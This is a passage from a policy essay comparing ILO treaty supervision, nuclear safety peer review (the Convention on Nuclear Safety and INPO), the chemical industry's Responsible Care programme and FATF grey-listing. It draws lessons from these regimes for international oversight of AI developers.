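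The experts probably cannot check many of a government's factual claims independently, even though they study the files before they meet and ILO staff support them. Their last full session ran from 1 to 13 December 2025. If they had divided the reports equally, each of the 20 members would have had about 71, plus the accompanying laws, statistics and union comments.

The Governing Body decided in November 2025 to reorganise the reporting. The ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026) explains that, from 2027, a government will file one report for each of 15 themes, such as child labour or wages, covering all the conventions it has ratified on that theme, instead of a separate report on each convention. In the ILO's example, an imaginary country would file between two and five of these reports a year. Governments will submit the reports through an online application. Once the experts have examined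 them, other governments will be able to read them, except for anything marked as restricted.

This should remove much repetition and may help the experts see how problems connect, for instance when weak inspection allows child labour to continue. During the transition, however, governments do not have to submit regular reports in 2026, only first reports and those that the experts, the conference committee or the Governing Body have specifically requested. A violation that began in 2026 could therefore go longer than usual without a regular review, unless a union raises it.

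### Who decides what the standard means

Reviewers have to interpret a standard to apply it, and the ILO's longest dispute is over how much freedom its experts have to do so. Convention 87, from 1948, protects the right of workers and employers to form organisations and to run their own activities and programmes, but it does not mention strikes. In 1952 the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, and the Committee of Experts later read the convention as protecting it.

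Employers' representatives objected that the experts had read into the treaty a right to strike that the states had not agreed to. In June 2012 the dispute stopped the conference committee from examining any country's case, including those unrelated to strikes. Negotiations within the ILO failed, and in November 2023 the Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether Convention 87 protects the right to strike.

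The employers argued that the experts should stop commenting on strikes until the Court had ruled. On 21 May 2026 the Court ruled, by ten votes to four, that the labour treaty protects the right to strike, as UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports.

In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice started with the convention's text. The convention doesn't name strikes, but the Court thought that striking could fall within the ordinary meaning of an organisation's "activities". It found nothing in the convention that excluded strikes, and it considered the right to strike consistent with the treaty's purpose. It then found support for treating that right as part of freedom of association in the two main UN human rights covenants, which most parties to Convention 87 have also joined. The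 records of the negotiations in the 1940s did not settle whether the convention protects the right to strike.

The Court's treatment of the experts matters most for review without inspectors. The employers were right that the experts cannot change a treaty by repeating their view of it. The Court held that statements by the ILO's supervisory bodies do not in themselves show that the parties agree on an interpretation. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading, but several had challenged it, so the Court concluded that there was no general agreement. But it said it could give the supervisory bodies' views "great weight", and it used them to confirm the answer it had reached by other means.

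The dispute therefore left the experts' reading intact and probably improved their standing. But the Court expressly did not decide what the right to strike includes or what conditions a government may attach to it. Disagreements that affect actual strikes are often about these details, such as how much notice a union must give or whether hospital staff may walk out. Employers can accept the opinion and still dispute the experts' views on every one of them. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but most likely not the end of the discussion.

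Reviewers of AI safety standards will face the same difficulty without a court to resolve it, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over the wording of OpenAI's framework. The ILO always had a court available, but its members took decades to agree to use it.

### Automated management joins the system

In June 2026 the conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, number 193, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The convention concerns people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) defines a digital labour platform partly by its use of automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists management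 by algorithm among the treaty's subjects, along with pay, safety and whether a worker counts as an employee.

The convention brings some automated management under the ILO's supervision, but only in states that ratify it and only once it is in force. If an app in such a state automatically suspended drivers when their ratings fell, the government would have to report on how its law deals with this, and a drivers' union could tell the experts that the appeals process consists of an automatic email. The experts could then ask the government how many suspended drivers had reached a human being. They would have no power to examine the software, so they would depend on what national inspectors or courts had found out about it.

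Governments that do not ratify the convention will still have to submit it to their national authorities, and the Governing Body could later ask them to report on it under Article 19. An ordinary employer that uses software to set its own staff's shifts would probably fall outside the definition of a platform, even if its software worked the same way as a platform's. Its workers would have to rely on older conventions, whose drafters did not have algorithms in mind.

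## Nuclear safety: peer review of governments and of plant operators

At the ILO, independent experts review governments' reports, whereas in nuclear power the reviewers are other parties bound by the same standard. Governments question one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that states negotiated in response to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. American plant operators visit one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that utilities founded in response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Neither system replaces inspectors, because the countries involved also have regulators who can enter a plant.

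### A treaty without penalties

The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. It sets broad duties instead of technical limits. For example, a government must have the safety of its existing plants reviewed and make sure that operators urgently carry out any reasonably practicable improvements.

The convention also requires each government to have a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, and to keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The country must license and inspect its plants and enforce the rules, revoking licences if necessary. The Council of Europe's AI convention also requires an oversight body, but lets each party choose the body's powers.

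The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency that hosts the review meetings, calls the treaty an incentive instrument. It relies on the parties' common interest in safety and on regular meetings, not on control and sanctions. A government that neglects its reactors can expect critical questions at these meetings, about every three years, but the treaty sets no penalty. The treaty is close to the kind of regime Chayes and Chayes recommend.

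### Questions from other governments

The latest cycle ended with a two-week meeting in Vienna in April 2026. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), national reports were due by 1 September 2025. Other governments had until 15 December to send written questions, and the answers were due by 16 March 2026.

Suppose a government reports that its coastal plant has diesel generators that start automatically if the power grid fails. Another government could ask how high above sea level the generators stand and how large a flood they could survive. A reactor engineer would quickly recognise a bad answer. But the treaty's reviewers don't visit plants, so they can't know if the flood doors have rusted open. A government can separately invite a team of foreign experts, and its next report should explain what it did about their findings.

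In Vienna the parties split into seven groups, each including countries with nuclear programmes of different sizes and countries with none. Each country was supposed to present its report and answer more questions, and its group then agreed on a review by consensus. A group can praise a practice, name a challenge the country faces, or suggest an improvement. The country's next report must respond to the challenges and suggestions.

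The groups recorded 229 items of praise, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions in 2026, which is fewer than one suggestion for each of the 79 parties that gave presentations. Either most countries are doing well or the reviewers are reluctant to criticize, and the need for consensus makes reluctance more likely. The groups also used different evaluation methods despite checklists meant to prevent this, so the counts are a poor guide to which countries run the safest plants.

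### What the public can read

The treaty keeps the debates on national reports confidential. The parties adopt a summary by consensus and publish it. The 2026 summary names the countries that failed to report, attend or answer questions, but it does not link any safety weakness to a specific country.

The summary is worded cautiously even about a fact that everyone at the meeting knew. It says that one party could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The party was Ukraine, whose Zaporizhzhia plant Russia occupies, but the summary gives only the plant's initials, in a footnote. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says openly that Russia's presence was preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively. Putting that on record through peer review could not return the plant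 to Ukraine's control.

By the time of the meeting, only 12 of the 98 parties had published their national reports on the IAEA's website, though some had published them on their own sites. The IAEA posts the rest 90 days after the meeting unless a government objects. A plant worker who knows about the rusted flood doors may therefore not see what the government wrote until the review is over. The treaty also gives outsiders no right to comment like the one unions have at the ILO.

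### Who took part in 2026

| Stage of the review | What happened among the 98 parties |
|---|---|
| National report | 13 sent none and 11 sent it late |
| Written questions to others | 33 asked none |
| Answers to written questions | 3 answered none |
| Review meeting | 11 stayed away |
| Presentation | 8 attended but gave none |

None of the 13 countries without a report has a nuclear power plant, so these gaps matter less than they seem to. China, which has dozens of reactors, reported late. Bangladesh is perhaps the most worrying case, because it is building its first nuclear plant and was one of the three countries that did not answer their written questions. Iran has a nuclear power plant but is not a party, so it does not have to submit a report.

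The parties that took part asked 5,481 written questions and received answers to almost 96% of them on time. But the summary also warns that a relatively high number of parties only partly met their obligations, as had happened at the previous two review meetings.

### Fukushima and the failed amendment

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power.

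Japan's nuclear regulator used to belong to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had required effective separation between regulation and promotion since 1996, but Japan went through several review meetings without making the regulator independent. The arrangement was public, and reviewers could ask about it, but they could not make Japan change it. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima accident.

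Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. The same aims would have guided safety improvements at existing plants, which was the controversial part because refitting an old reactor can be very expensive. Opponents, including the United States, also argued that ratification would take years and leave countries bound by different versions of the treaty.

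A diplomatic conference in February 2015 could not agree on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration has similar aims but calls only for reasonably practicable or achievable improvements at existing plants. It creates no new requirements, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Governments do now report on how they follow the declaration, and the 2026 summary found, based on the governments' own reports, that they were still in line with it.

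### Operators visit one another's plants

INPO's chapter of the NRC report describes visits far more thorough than anything under the treaty. A full review brings about 18 to 25 specialists to a plant, many of them from other companies. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and fire protection, and observe refuelling where possible. A smaller team visits about two years later, midway between full reviews. The reviewers would have a good chance of noticing the rusted flood doors.

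The reviewers compare the plant with INPO's own standards, which are often stricter than federal rules. At the end, they tell the company's chief executive what they found and give the plant a score from 1 to 5. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a 1 means excellent and a 5 means the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced. At that time, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

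INPO lacks the independence of the ILO's experts. Members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million, chief executives of the companies it reviews sit on its board, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan, mainly from those companies. The industry expected to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The advantage of using industry staff is that they know what a badly run control room looks like and take what they learn back to their own plants.

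### Why a poor score matters

Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. If a company ignores a problem, INPO can take the matter to its board of directors and, as a last step, suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never done so.

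A poor evaluation can also cost money. INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, and the results affect what members pay. A suspended company would have trouble getting insurance.

Plant operators also face the threat of action by the federal regulator, the NRC. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Rees thought INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but under unusual conditions. The industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

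Claims Journal gives the regulator less credit and attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private reviews. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the threat of action by the regulator can work without anyone mentioning it. INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that INPO finds and the company has not reported.

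INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that employees will speak frankly to the reviewers. People who live near a plant therefore can't find out what score it received. But they can read the NRC's published inspection reports, which makes INPO's secrecy easier to accept. If INPO were the only reviewer, residents would have to trust the operators entirely.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

The industry's performance improved greatly between the early 1980s and 2007, according to INPO's figures. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. The improvement has lasted, although emergency shutdowns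 rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

It is much harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. Every American nuclear operator has belonged to INPO from the start, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Serious accidents are also too rare for anyone to measure a change in their frequency, and a plant can run for years without interruption while a dangerous fault develops.

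In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither federal inspection nor some two decades of peer review had prevented it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, issued recommendations to every American plant and sent teams to check the response. The case is evidence that peer review can miss a serious fault but can also spread the lesson quickly afterwards.

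People in the industry give INPO only part of the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives most of the credit to the teams at the utilities. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) lists INPO alongside the utilities, the NRC and the NRC's greater focus on risk.

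### Responsible Care, a programme without inspections

The American chemical industry tried something similar without outside reviewers. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
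|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the company | INPO staff and visiting peers | The company itself |
| What they assess | How well the plant runs | Whether the company has adopted the programme's practices |
| What may follow a bad result | Higher insurance costs, pressure from other chief executives, action by the NRC | Offers of help, informal pressure |

The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For instance, a company had to reduce waste but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper might have been enough. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. Antitrust law also limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

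King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. Federal law required factories to report their emissions to the inventory whether or not they had joined the programme. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Chemicals differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so the researchers weighted emissions of each of 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. If the estimate for a paint factory was 100 units and it emitted 130, it was dirtier than its peers. They averaged these results for each company, giving its larger facilities more weight, and tracked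 the changes from year to year.

They found that companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than others in their branch. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an observer who looked only at members would have seen real progress and might have credited the programme.

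King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made companies worse. When they compared each company with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left during the period, so that test had little data to draw on. Members might also have reported their emissions more accurately at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not make members improve faster than other companies.

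They suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If customers and regulators can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company can join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one programme and the contrast with INPO are not enough to establish it as a general law.

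### Outside certification and later studies

The industry did change the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 it required independent certification for all participants, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* recounts. King later cited a federal report that credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in helping the programme, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

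A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and gave further reason to doubt the original programme. Companies choose whether to join, so the researchers tried to correct for this by using factors that influence membership but should not otherwise affect pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive, but they also cite researchers who found such programmes quite effective.

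Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution data end before certification became compulsory, so their result does not show whether certification helped. In a separate study, they found that membership was associated with fewer accidents. The programme may have been better at preventing accidents, which frighten the public and damage the whole industry, than at reducing routine pollution that few people notice.

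### The nuclear analogy for AI

Writers on AI often draw lessons from nuclear history, but they seldom discuss the Convention on Nuclear Safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 works that draw such lessons. Many of them discuss the IAEA as a model, and others discuss arms control, liability law or domestic regulators. The survey does not discuss the Convention.

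The IAEA's best-known inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, not whether reactors are safe. Much of the debate about an "IAEA for AI" concerns the first kind of check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the objection that AI is only software by pointing out that training a frontier model takes huge amounts of equipment and energy. That scale helps an inspector find a data centre, but it is much less help in judging whether the developer's safeguards work.

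The Convention on Nuclear Safety is in some ways a good model for an AI treaty. Its duties are broad enough to still apply as technology changes, and countries can keep their own regulatory systems and don't have to admit foreign inspectors. A similar AI treaty could require governments to explain how they test frontier models and oversee developers, then answer written questions from other governments. The first reports would probably be weak, but thousands of specific questions could reveal which governments had no answers.

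The nuclear treaty is hard to copy for AI mainly because the countries it covers must already have an inspectorate. A government reporting on its reactors can draw on what its own officials have seen inside them. Most governments have no comparable access to AI developers, so they would be passing on what companies had told them. An AI treaty could require governments to create a regulator, as the nuclear treaty does, but that would be a much larger step than agreeing to peer review.

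This review schedule would also be too slow for AI. INPO dated its chapter for the 2026 review January 2025, fifteen months before the meeting, and the next meeting is in April 2029. A reactor's safety report stays useful that long because reactors change slowly, but a report on an AI model would be out of date.

An INPO for AI would avoid some of these problems, because reviewers from other companies could examine the systems themselves, and more often. The companies also share an interest in preventing a disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the entire industry's reputation. He proposes that lawmakers use an insurance mandate to encourage a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally one that the developers own together. This would resemble the utilities' insurer. Trout works for a company that insures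 AI, although it did not fund the paper.

AI companies share the consequences of each other's accidents only partly. After Three Mile Island, customers of a badly run utility generally could not switch to a better one, whereas customers of an AI company can move to a rival the same day. A developer might therefore gain from a competitor's accident if governments did not respond by restricting all developers. Peer visits would also be riskier, because an Anthropic engineer checking OpenAI's test environment might see its next model, while an engineer from another utility can inspect a pump without learning much that would help win over its owner's customers. Competition need not rule out such visits, since American utilities have kept sharing safety information even where they now compete. National security rules could be a greater obstacle. US export controls have already forced INPO to limit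 what it shares with foreign operators.

The evidence on Responsible Care is also a reason to be cautious about judging AI companies by the industry groups they join. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored better than other companies on the White House pledges, but that comparison used documents the companies had chosen to publish. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent public record of how often each company's safeguards fail, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fall short for years before anyone could show that it had.

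Governments will soon review one another on one small part of AI safety. At the 2026 meeting, they identified the growing use of AI in work related to nuclear safety as a common concern, including the difficulty of checking that such systems work properly. The meeting's president recommended that each country describe its situation in its 2029 report, where applicable, which would let other governments ask who checked the software.

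## The Financial Action Task Force: peer evaluation backed by a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that the G7 founded in 1989, has governments review one another's controls on money laundering. Like governments that question one another about nuclear safety, it can't fine a country for a bad result. But it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks around the world act on it.

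FATF's 40 Recommendations set out how countries should fight money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime), the financing of terrorism, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. For example, a country should make money laundering a crime and require banks to verify their customers' identities. Governments make a political commitment to follow the Recommendations, rather than ratifying a treaty, through FATF or one of its regional sister bodies. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in this network.

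### Rules on paper and results in practice

FATF calls its peer review of a country a mutual evaluation. Evaluators rate the country's laws and institutions against each Recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They separately rate how well the system works, from high to low, on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities use financial intelligence to investigate crime.

The two sets of ratings can differ widely. In an imaginary country, the law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, as FATF asks. Last year the banks filed nine reports, and the police followed up none of them. Evaluators could rate the country compliant on the reporting rule but low on the use of financial intelligence.

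### One evaluation, step by step

The procedures that FATF (2024) adopted for its current round set out a long timetable.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 18 months before the final debate | The country and FATF's staff agree on the timetable |
| 7 months before the visit | The country submits its laws and its account of its own risks |
| 5 months before the visit | The evaluators send a first draft on the laws, and the country has three weeks to comment |
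| 4 months before the visit | The country sends evidence on the 11 outcomes |
| The visit | The evaluators spend about 13 to 16 working days in the country |
| At least 29 weeks after the visit | FATF's members debate and adopt the report |
| Normally within six weeks of adoption | FATF publishes it |

The team usually has five or six experts in law, finance and policing, mostly from other member countries. Before the team travels, FATF also asks other governments how well the country cooperates with them. If the imaginary country ignored a foreign prosecutor's requests for bank records, the evaluators can learn of it this way. The country sees this feedback and can reply.

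The evaluators count only laws that are in force by the end of the visit. They meet government officials and private firms, and can meet the firms alone if they fear that people would hold back in front of officials.

During the visit, the evaluators assess how well national supervisors check the banks, but do not inspect the banks themselves. The host country drafts the programme, the two sides agree on it at least three weeks ahead, and most meetings should take place in one location. The evaluators can ask for more meetings, but they have no legal power to open a bank's files. In the imaginary country, they could ask why a bank with thousands of offshore clients had reported none of them, but only the supervisor could examine the bank's accounts.

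After the visit, the country comments on two drafts, and reviewers from other countries check the second one for consistency with FATF's standards and earlier decisions. FATF's members then discuss the report for three or four hours, usually focusing on about five disputed issues. They can change the text only by consensus, so a country that dislikes a rating has to persuade everyone, which is a useful protection against leniency. In the nuclear reviews, by contrast, the groups need consensus to record a criticism.

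Every country also gets a short list of priority actions and has three years to carry them out (FATF 2022). Countries with good ratings report on their own progress. Experts from other countries check the progress of countries with weaker ratings, and FATF may put the countries with the worst ratings on the grey list.

### Getting on and off the grey list

FATF puts a country under observation if its evaluation meets any one of four tests:

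- At least 15 Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant.
- At least three such ratings among six core Recommendations, which cover matters such as criminalising terrorist financing and reporting suspicious transactions.
- A low or moderate rating on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two low ones.
- A low rating on at least six outcomes.

A single rating can therefore change the result. A country with eight moderate ratings and one low rating would pass the third test, but it would fail if the evaluators lowered one of the moderate ratings to low.

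FATF then gives priority to countries that could do more damage to the financial system: its own members, high-income countries, and countries with a broad money supply above $10 billion. Each country normally has a year to carry out its priority actions. If it hasn't largely done so, FATF agrees a revised plan with deadlines, asks for a commitment from senior politicians, and publicly names the country.

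FATF's *grey list* (2026), officially titled "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", describes the countries on it as actively working with FATF to fix their problems. A country that refuses to commit to fixing them, or makes too little progress, risks a harsher public statement. FATF can call for extra checks on business with that country and eventually for countermeasures. The separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

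To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and then receive a second visit from a team of at least five people. The visit normally lasts two days, and the team checks that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. FATF's members decide at a later meeting whether to remove the country from the list.

The recent list changes below come from the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025), its notices of February 2026 and June 2026, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

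| Meeting | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None | Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia |
| October 2026 | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco |

More countries left the list than joined it, but this is weak evidence that controls are improving worldwide. FATF published the first two reports of its current round of evaluations only in December 2025. A year of observation follows, so countries that did badly would probably not join the list before 2027.

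### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the list

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024, after finding weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit transactions. The government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. It then strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and cooperated more with foreign investigators, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Investigations and prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing also increased.

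On 19 June 2026 FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed its plan, which allowed a visit to go ahead. FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October, two years and five days after adding it.

The rise in prosecutions is better evidence of change than a new law, because prosecutors had to use the law. It still doesn't show that criminals laundered less money. They could have moved to methods the police hadn't noticed, and nobody has a reliable count of successful laundering to compare with the number of cases.

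The regional body for West Africa will keep working with the government to sustain the reforms. FATF will have less leverage now that the country is off the list, although it can relist a country that lets its reforms lapse.

### How banks give the list its force

Grey-listing does not oblige a bank to stop doing business with a country. In the United States, banks' duties come from national law, and a listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer with a link to the country, as National Law Review explains. But banks must consider a country's controls when they judge the risk of a correspondent account, which is an account that a foreign bank holds with them. Banks use these accounts to send payments abroad.

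A large American bank may earn only modest fees from handling payments for a small bank in a listed country. If it has to spend more on checking those payments, and fears a penalty for missing a suspicious one, it may close the account. The small bank's customers then pay more to send money abroad, or wait longer. FATF's finding therefore costs the country money even though FATF itself has imposed no penalty. The International Labour Organization can publish equally severe findings, but banks have no routine reason to act on them.

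The same mechanism makes the penalty hard to control. Once FATF lists a country, thousands of banks decide separately how to respond, and some may react far more strongly than the finding justifies.

### What the listings have changed

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that FATF's public list led international banks to move resources away from listed states and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. This is good evidence that a market penalty can speed up legislation. However, passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and the finding does not show how often governments used these laws.

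In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. For an economy of $50 billion, that would be $3.8 billion. Listed countries, like those the ILO criticises, often have other problems that could also reduce inflows, so the researchers used a machine learning method to select which of many possible factors to adjust for.

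The estimated effect of the list could still include the effects of something missing from the data, such as a banking scandal that led to both a bad evaluation and capital flight.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (April 2026) looked for a sudden change in inflows when FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Slow-moving problems in a country are unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. But this approach misses money that left earlier, when investors read the evaluation and guessed what was coming, so the total effect may be larger.

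The same study found that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows after they left the list. A bank that has closed an account may see little reason to reopen it. Because some of the loss lasts, governments have a stronger reason to avoid the list than to get off it quickly. allAfrica similarly warns that removal does not guarantee Côte d'Ivoire cheaper borrowing or more foreign capital.

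### Objections and FATF's replies

A government may pass laws to satisfy the evaluators and then neglect them. The rule about which laws count encourages governments to rush laws through before the evaluators visit. FATF addresses this mainly by rating results separately, and the ratings suggest that evaluators aren't misled by laws that exist only on paper. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84% of outcomes in the world's least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

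The current round of evaluations should also make neglect riskier. Evaluations now come every six years instead of about every ten, according to AML Intelligence, and FATF can reopen a rating between evaluations if it learns that a country has seriously regressed. The two-day visit before removal from the list seems a weaker safeguard because a government has months to prepare for it, although the visitors should already know the country well from its progress reports.

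The 84% figure also supports the complaint that the standards ask too much of countries with few trained investigators. Chayes and Chayes would expect such countries to need help more than pressure. A poor country probably also has fewer alternatives when a foreign bank leaves, so the same listing can hurt it more than it hurts Monaco.

FATF has accepted part of this argument. A least developed country now normally gets two years of observation instead of one, and FATF can leave it out of active review if the reviewers agree that it poses no significant risk. In October 2026 the members also agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). These changes make a poor country less likely to end up on the list, but they don't soften the banks' reaction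 if it does.

Charities face a similar problem. A bank may find it cheaper to close the account of a small aid group in a risky country than to check each of its payments. FATF insists that extra checks on Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or the money migrants send home. In June 2026 it also updated its Recommendation on terrorist sanctions to allow for humanitarian assistance, as Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026) notes. The update should reduce a bank's legal worries, but it doesn't make the charity's account more profitable.

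The objection about influence is harder to answer. FATF's roughly 40 members write the standards and decide on the list for the whole network. Experts from non-member countries can join the groups that review listed countries, and FATF (2025) has invited Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria to take part in its meetings as guests, who can argue their case but don't make the decisions.

FATF members face the same evaluations as other countries, and FATF has listed a member, South Africa. But public statements require consensus, so a powerful country with loyal allies might be able to keep itself off the list. FATF adopted its new report on the United States in October 2026 and is due to publish it in December. If a major financial power ever met the criteria for listing, FATF's decision would show how equally it treats its members.

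### Certifying countries for AI

FATF appeals to people designing AI institutions because it gives force to standards that no treaty makes binding. Ho and colleagues cite it as one precedent for an international AI governance organisation.

Trager, Harack and colleagues developed the idea furthest in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would assess whether a country's laws met agreed standards and whether its regulator enforced them, much as FATF rates both a country's rules and their results. Two of them worked at Microsoft, which would be subject to such rules.

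National regulators would continue to check the developers, which should help protect secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the international body to monitor companies on its behalf.

The paper outlines licences for models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. There is little agreement on where to set such thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest computing thresholds ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

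Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones by refusing their goods made with AI, and could stop selling them advanced chips. To get its certificate, a country might have to put these restrictions into its own law, and it would then lose the certificate if it failed to enforce them. Under most agreements, each state can leave punishment to others. But the arrangement could break down if one or two of the largest markets left.

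Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major countries could start such a system and let others join later. They also recognise that powerful states have conflicting interests in AI, and that some might use the monitoring to learn about their rivals' technology.

Rating results would be harder for AI than for money laundering. An evaluator can ask a finance ministry how many launderers the country has convicted, though convictions are an imperfect measure. An AI regulator could report how many models it tested, but the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that current tests could not certify a system as safe. A country might therefore earn its certificate mainly for having the right laws and an active regulator.

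### Who would play the part of the banks

Banks are unusually well placed to put pressure on listed countries. Money crossing a border usually passes through them, they already record where it comes from, and their own regulators can punish them for careless dealings. A public list for AI safety would need businesses in a similar position.

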